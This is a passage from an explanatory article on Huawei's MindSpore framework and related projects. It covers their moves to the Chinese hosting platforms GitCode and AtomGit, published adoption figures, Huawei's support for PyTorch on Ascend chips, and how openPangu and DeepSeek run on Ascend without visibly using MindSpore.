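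In 2024 developers complained that GitCode had copied their GitHub projects in bulk without asking. GitCode openly presents the copying as a service, saying it synchronises more than two million GitHub projects around the clock, including all the most popular ones, because GitHub is slow to reach from China. That is a reasonable purpose, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. Although open-source licences generally permit copying, some public GitHub projects have no such licence, and their owners have not given other websites permission to republish them. Even where copying is legal, a copied page can give the impression that the developer has joined GitCode.

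The openGauss database moved to GitCode in April 2025. That month MindSpore was still directing readers to Gitee for its code.

On 28 October 2025 the foundation and its partners combined GitCode with AtomGit, so one account works on both. Pandaily lists the new platform's developers as the foundation, Alibaba Cloud, CSDN, Beihang University and an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Huawei and OpenHarmony were among those that planned to join. Both names remain in use. The foundation published OpenHarmony 6.1 on GitCode in July 2026, according to IT168, while the NearLink code appeared in the project's official AtomGit repository.

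openEuler had moved to AtomGit by January 2026, and its maintainers' weekly notes show what such a move involves. Some transferred pull requests displayed no changes, so when someone merged them, the platform marked them as complete although the code had never entered the project. openEuler (2026) describes the repair: the maintainers reopened the requests and merged them again, but five now conflicted with newer code and needed help from their authors. The following week they corrected bug reports whose numbers no longer matched the order in which people had filed them. That repair could break links in older pull requests, as openEuler warned.

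MindSpore appears to have followed the same month. It has formally moved to AtomGit, according to a notice dated 24 January 2026 in a copy of its repository on GitLink, another Chinese hosting site. The notice does not come from MindSpore's or AtomGit's own website, but it is fairly strong evidence because the copy includes the project's ordinary code changes up to the day before the notice.

### Why move?

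GitCode's stated advantages are faster access from China, documentation in Chinese and support during Chinese working hours. The foundation describes AtomGit as neutral and run for the public benefit. It says the platform also supports Chinese AI chips and hosts models and datasets alongside code, which is useful for a framework built around Ascend, such as MindSpore.

Other motives can only be inferred. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, an American company, and has restricted developers in sanctioned countries before. A Chinese project can reduce that risk by keeping its main repository in China and a mirror on GitHub, as MindSpore did. That risk doesn't explain MindSpore's move from Gitee to AtomGit, since both are Chinese. The foundation's backing and Huawei's part in GitCode are likelier reasons. Gitee's review may have damaged trust, but MindSpore stayed for more than three years afterward,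 so the review was probably not the immediate cause.

OpenHarmony and openEuler have a simpler reason than MindSpore to use AtomGit, because the foundation that owns them also supports the platform. MindSpore's code is now hosted there too, although the foundation did not list MindSpore as a project a month earlier. Moving the repository did not transfer the MindSpore trademark to the foundation or give it a say in the project's governance.

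The move may also make it harder for foreigners to contribute. In late January 2026 openEuler's maintainers reported that AtomGit had added support for French phone numbers, which suggests that some developers in France had been unable to register or verify an account. Many developers abroad already use GitHub, but a project that wants their contributions now has to persuade them to join another website first.

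## How widely are the three projects used, and why does Huawei also support PyTorch?

Most users of OpenHarmony and openEuler get them already installed on a device or server. Developers have to choose MindSpore, and most of them already use PyTorch. Huawei also supports PyTorch so it can sell Ascend chips to people who don't want to rewrite their code. Some of the most important recent work on those chips doesn't visibly use MindSpore.

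### The published figures

| Project | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHarmony | 1.35 billion | Devices in its "ecosystem" | August 2026 |
| HarmonyOS 6 | 80 million | Devices running Huawei's own system | 20 August 2026 |
| openEuler | 16 million | Installations of systems based on openEuler | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
| MindSpore | 13 million | Downloads since March 2020 | December 2025 |

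Every number in the table comes from Huawei or a project community. Eric Xu presented the OpenHarmony and HarmonyOS figures at a conference in Shenzhen on 28 August 2026, according to IT168. Huawei expected HarmonyOS 6 to pass 100 million devices before the end of the year. The 1.35 billion figure has no breakdown by device type and no estimate of how many devices are still in use. It probably includes the HarmonyOS 6 devices, which would make up about 6% of the total. Many of the others are presumably appliances, industrial equipment and devices with older versions of HarmonyOS. Companies have built more than 100 versions of OpenHarmony for particular industries.

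In a November 2025 press release, *Empowering AI Acceleration*, openEuler forecast that its installed base would exceed 16 million by the end of the year. That figure includes commercial systems that other companies build on openEuler.

MindSpore's community announced its download figure at a summit in Hangzhou. The Chinese news site 环球网 also reported 52,000 contributors, 3,100 uses in industry and nearly 2,500 academic papers. It repeated a claim that MindSpore ranks first in China and second in the world among AI frameworks, but didn't say by what measure.

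Downloads, devices and installations can't be ranked against one another. MindSpore's 13 million downloads could represent far fewer people, because one developer may download it dozens of times and automatic testing systems often fetch a new copy for every run. But a company can also download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. A phone counts as one device even if its owner never thinks about the operating system. Contributor numbers are no better as a common measure. The projects claim 52,000 contributors for MindSpore, 23,000 for openEuler and 13,000 for OpenHarmony, the reverse of their order in the table.

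There is less independent evidence of how widely the projects are used. Intel, Arm and AMD have joined openEuler, and AMD says it has fully adapted its server processors to the system, which a chipmaker would be unlikely to do for software with few buyers. IT168 reports that demand for OpenHarmony still comes mainly from state-owned companies and government bodies. Leng Qinjie, an operating-system specialist, told the site that weak demand was the biggest obstacle, along with the cost of changing systems and users' habits.

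Recent research on Ascend chips gives a rough idea of how widely MindSpore is used. *AcOrch* (2026), a paper on training a type of neural network for connected data, lists PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore as frameworks that run on Ascend. But four other Ascend papers from 2026, discussed below, all use PyTorch. This is a small sample, and researchers who publish in English may favour PyTorch more than Chinese companies do. More than 250 organisations in China contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). The Linux Foundation is the PyTorch Foundation's parent, so it is counting its own supporters.

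### Why a framework is harder to establish

Huawei phones come with HarmonyOS, so buyers don't choose it separately. Servers can also come with openEuler, and because it is a Linux system, most of a buyer's existing Linux programs need little or no change to run on it.

A framework has no such advantage. A company's models, training programs and data-processing code are written for one framework, and its engineers know that framework's quirks and faults. Most published models come with PyTorch code, as do the libraries built on them. A team that switches ends up with the same model, but first has to rewrite its code, find substitutes for the libraries, and test the new version against the old one, because small differences in rounding or default settings can change a model's results.

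Even changing chips within PyTorch can be awkward. *PanguMotion* (2026) describes moving a traffic-movement prediction system to Ascend. The researchers kept PyTorch Lightning, a library that simplifies PyTorch training, and set it to use the Ascend chip. They also had to replace several software packages and two forms of attention, the operation by which a model weighs how parts of its input relate to each other, because both forms required a graphics chip. One of them, neighbourhood attention, covers only nearby parts of the input. The researchers replaced it with an ordinary version that doesn't have this limit, which changed the model itself. The new system responded about as fast as the original, but moving to MindSpore would have meant rewriting the rest of the code too.

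MindSpore Lite ships inside HarmonyOS, so phone owners get it with the operating system. It may well run on more devices than the full MindSpore framework.

### How Huawei supports PyTorch

Huawei first responded with torch_npu, the PyTorch add-on for Ascend chips. It matches each PyTorch operation to a CANN program that runs it on the chip (*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, 2026). Developers load torch_npu alongside PyTorch and can keep most of their existing code.

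Huawei has built further tools on the adapter. Ascend's *MindSpeed* library speeds up the training of large models by dividing them among many chips. It requires PyTorch and torch_npu, and its stated purpose is to let customers move their models to Ascend quickly. A related kit, MindSpeed LLM, lists supported models for both PyTorch and MindSpore. Ascend's *torchtitan-npu* connects the chips to torchtitan, PyTorch's library for large-scale training.

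Some of this work reduces MindSpore's advantage from compiling whole graphs in advance. An extension for Inductor, the compiler behind torch.compile, can give PyTorch users on Ascend some of the same benefit. The CANN project's instructions for running part of a DeepSeek model, *deepseek v4 flash tilelang and inductorAF*, load this extension alongside PyTorch and torch_npu.

In 2023 Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the framework, and later helped start its working group on support for different chips. Fred Li, who heads Huawei's open-source team for computing, told the Linux Foundation that this work had made Ascend "the first additional platform in PyTorch". Huawei now wants native support, which would mean PyTorch's own developers build, release and distribute the Ascend version with the rest of the framework. Li said in September 2026 that the company was still working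 towards this.

Huawei's Chinese competitors also support PyTorch. That month Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation at its highest level, and Ant Group joined at a lower one. Cambricon wants PyTorch to work equally well with any maker's chip, and it has no obvious reason to prefer a framework led by Huawei, its direct rival.

Then, in 2025, Xu committed Huawei to opening CANN, and code from CANN projects is now on GitCode. This matters to PyTorch users because a missing or slow operation often has to be fixed below the framework. Outside programmers can now study more of that layer and write their own operations for it instead of waiting for Huawei.

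Huawei also supports vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models to many users at once. Like PyTorch, vLLM belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. The version for Huawei's Ascend chips is a separate plugin that rewrites or overrides large parts of the original. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* found that the plugin supported only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the supported features varied from version to version. Developers of SGLang, a similar program, publish their own instructions for Ascend.

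PyTorch on Ascend still wastes a good deal of computing power. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the software only partly applied common improvements to training programs, such as merging several small operations into one. Their AI agent looks at how a mature compiler optimises the same program for a graphics chip, rewrites the Ascend version along similar lines, measures the result and tries again. The rewritten programs ran 1.7 times faster on average across four tasks, and nearly twice as fast on 27 record-setting programs from a contest to train a small language model quickly.

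This finding can support the case for either framework. It suggests that PyTorch code moved to Ascend often runs well below the chip's potential, so a framework designed around the chip could be faster. But Chen and colleagues recovered much of the lost speed without changing frameworks. If AI agents make such rewriting easy, they will also make it easier to move to MindSpore, though moving will then bring a smaller gain in speed.

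### openPangu and MiniCPM

Huawei has more reason than anyone to use MindSpore, so its own models are a good test of MindSpore's role. Huawei describes openPangu, its family of open models, as a best-practice reference for using Ascend, according to 每日经济新闻's *华为：openPangu-2.0预训练、SFT代码和后训练RL代码正式开源* (2026). The larger model in the second generation, openPangu-2.0-Pro, has 505 billion parameters, of which about 18 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Huawei trained it on Ascend chips with about 34 trillion tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026). Yu Chengdong, who runs the company's device business, explained its relatively modest size by saying that most of Huawei's computing power went to other Chinese companies.

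On 28 September 2026 Huawei published two sets of training code. One is for reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and its weights adjusted to improve the scores. 李 (2026) reports in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* that Huawei built this code around VERL, an outside open-source project, and added patches and optimisations for Ascend. Huawei's example of good practice therefore shows customers how to do reinforcement learning on Ascend with a tool that normally works with PyTorch.

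The other set covers pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from a large body of text, and fine-tuning on chosen examples. 李 calls it a unified training framework and lists what it can do, but doesn't name the AI framework underneath. MindSpeed LLM supports both MindSpore and PyTorch, so the choice can't be inferred from Huawei's usual tools. Huawei may have used MindSpore for some of openPangu's pretraining, but it hasn't made that a selling point.

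MiniCPM, a family of small models from the Chinese company ModelBest, can be trained on Ascend without MindSpore, even though ModelBest is a prominent MindSpore user. ModelBest's co-founder Liu Zhiyuan was a featured speaker at the MindSpore summit in December 2025, and 环球网 reported that Liu's team had developed the MiniCPM series on MindSpore. Nine months later, *ForgeTrain* (2026) described AI-written programs that use PyTorch to train MiniCPM5 on Ascend. This doesn't prove that ModelBest has left MindSpore, since it may use both frameworks, or different ones for different generations.

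The programs in *ForgeTrain* switch off PyTorch's automatic recording of operations and calculate gradients by following a fixed sequence of backward steps, written out in advance. This avoids building a new record at every training step, a benefit MindSpore also offers through source transformation. But someone has to update the sequence by hand whenever the model changes, whereas MindSpore's compiler generates it.

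### DeepSeek on Ascend

DeepSeek matters more to Ascend than any other outside developer. On 30 September 2026 it published Ascend versions of TileLang, a language for writing fast chip operations, and of its libraries for calculation and for communication between chips. 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* that every TileLang operation DeepSeek uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. TileLang translates the programmer's instructions into Ascend C, Huawei's lower-level language for the chips, so developers can use it without MindSpore. The setup steps in *TileLang Integration*, a guide to the Ascend compiler AscendNPU-IR, include installing the PyTorch adapter.

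DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program that serves its models to customers, on 20 October, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). The version of DeepInfer that it actually uses in production on Ascend followed on 1 December. DeepSeek also published measurements from its own service, set beside those of a competitor it didn't name:

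| Measure | Ascend 950 | Unnamed competitor | Ascend as a share of competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 135% (longer is worse) |
| Output speed for each user | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second | 58% |
| Reading prompts, per card | 26,030 tokens a second | 77,740 tokens a second | 33% |
| Writing answers, per card | 7,409 tokens a second | 17,840 tokens a second | 42% |
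| Revenue per card per hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

The per-card figures come from *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026), a report on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. Most of the industry believes the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026).

TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) points out that the Ascend results cover only two hours of DeepSeek's own traffic. The results also depend heavily on caching. The average request contained about 98,400 tokens, but DeepSeek reused stored results for 97.2% of the input, leaving about 2,750 new tokens to process per request. If requests rarely repeated earlier input, users would wait much longer for the first token.

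The revenue figures are estimates based on DeepSeek's off-peak prices, and they leave out the cost of cards, electricity and staff. By these estimates, an Ascend card would earn more per yuan spent if it cost less than about 37% as much per hour to own and run as the competitor's card. DeepSeek didn't publish those costs. The comparison may not matter much to a Chinese company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips.

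Other companies can't reproduce DeepSeek's whole service from the published code. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told 科技日报 (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that DeepSeek had not fully released several parts, including the cache shared between machines and the software that spreads requests among copies of the model. Zhong still thought the release would spare other teams much trial and error. Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that Ascend's supporters had long had to adapt software tuned for Nvidia's CUDA, with slow returns.

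MindSpore doesn't appear in any of these accounts of DeepSeek's releases. The method DeepSeek has published for using the chip relies on DeepSeek's own software and Huawei's lower-level tools. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia, so a framework centred on Ascend would be an odd foundation for it. MindSpore is therefore very unlikely to have an important role in the service.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship between the two companies as an exchange. DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs, and Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove what its chips can do. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. If they are right, Huawei will have won Ascend's most valuable customer without converting it to MindSpore. That would suit the strategy Huawei restated in September 2026, when rotating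 chairman Wang Tao said the company would earn its AI revenue from hardware and support the training of all the mainstream models.

### What MindSpore still offers

MindSpore's best technical argument concerns very large machines. Huawei sells SuperPoDs, groups of servers linked so closely that they can work as one computer. In December 2025 Jin Xuefeng presented HyperParallel, a set of MindSpore features for programming them, and planned a full release for the first half of 2026. It has three parts:

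- HyperOffload keeps some of a model's data in memory shared across the SuperPoD, because the fast memory attached to each chip is small. MindSpore claims at least 20% faster training and 70% longer inputs when the model is in use.
- HyperMPMD lets different chips run different programs at once. In the usual method every chip runs the same program on different data, so some chips may sit idle when the work is uneven. The claimed gain is at least 15% better use of the chips.
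- HyperShard lets developers state how they want to divide a model and leaves the details of the hardware to the framework. MindSpore says this cuts the work of adapting a new algorithm to less than a day.

These are the project's own figures, and 环球网 gives no baseline for them, but the ideas are sensible. Reinforcement learning is a natural use for HyperMPMD because some chips can generate answers while others update the model. Yet Huawei chose VERL for this kind of training in openPangu-2.0, and DeepSeek uses its own scheduling software to run its service on a 128-card Ascend SuperPoD. HyperParallel may be easier to use than either approach, but customers can use these machines without it.

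MindSpore may also be faster than PyTorch on ordinary Ascend systems. *AcOrch* cites earlier tests by others in which MindSpore outperformed PyTorch on the chips. Huawei has improved its PyTorch support since then, so a buyer would want a new comparison.

MindSpore is also used in science and engineering. The Shanghai design institute of COMAC, China's state-owned airliner maker, used it to build an AI assistant for designing wing sections, according to 崔. 环球网 reports that the assistant reduces several weeks of aerodynamic design to an interactive session. Such work often starts from equations and simulation data, so an institute writing new software has less PyTorch code to replace. China Merchants Bank has trained a model with at least ten billion parameters on MindSpore and uses it for more than a hundred tasks, including sorting customer complaints. Both organisations are closely connected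 to the state and may value a Chinese supplier for reasons other than speed.

Teaching MindSpore at universities could eventually reduce PyTorch's lead in the number of developers trained to use each framework. A teaching programme that Beijing Normal University developed with MindSpore has reached more than 100 universities and 400 teachers. In early 2026 MindSpore also gave shopping credit worth 50 or 100 yuan for the best forum posts solving set problems, and offered 100,000 yuan in prizes in a contest to write Ascend operations using AI. Entrants could use tools other than MindSpore's own, so the project was partly promoting Huawei's Ascend chips.

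The remaining argument for MindSpore is that if Chinese developers lost their place in the PyTorch project, Huawei would still have a framework that its own engineers understand and can change. That risk looks small at present, and PyTorch's published code would stay available. But maintaining a separate version of PyTorch would take skilled people, and Huawei keeps such people employed by developing MindSpore. MindSpore doesn't need millions of users to serve as a backup, but it does need enough to find its faults before an emergency.
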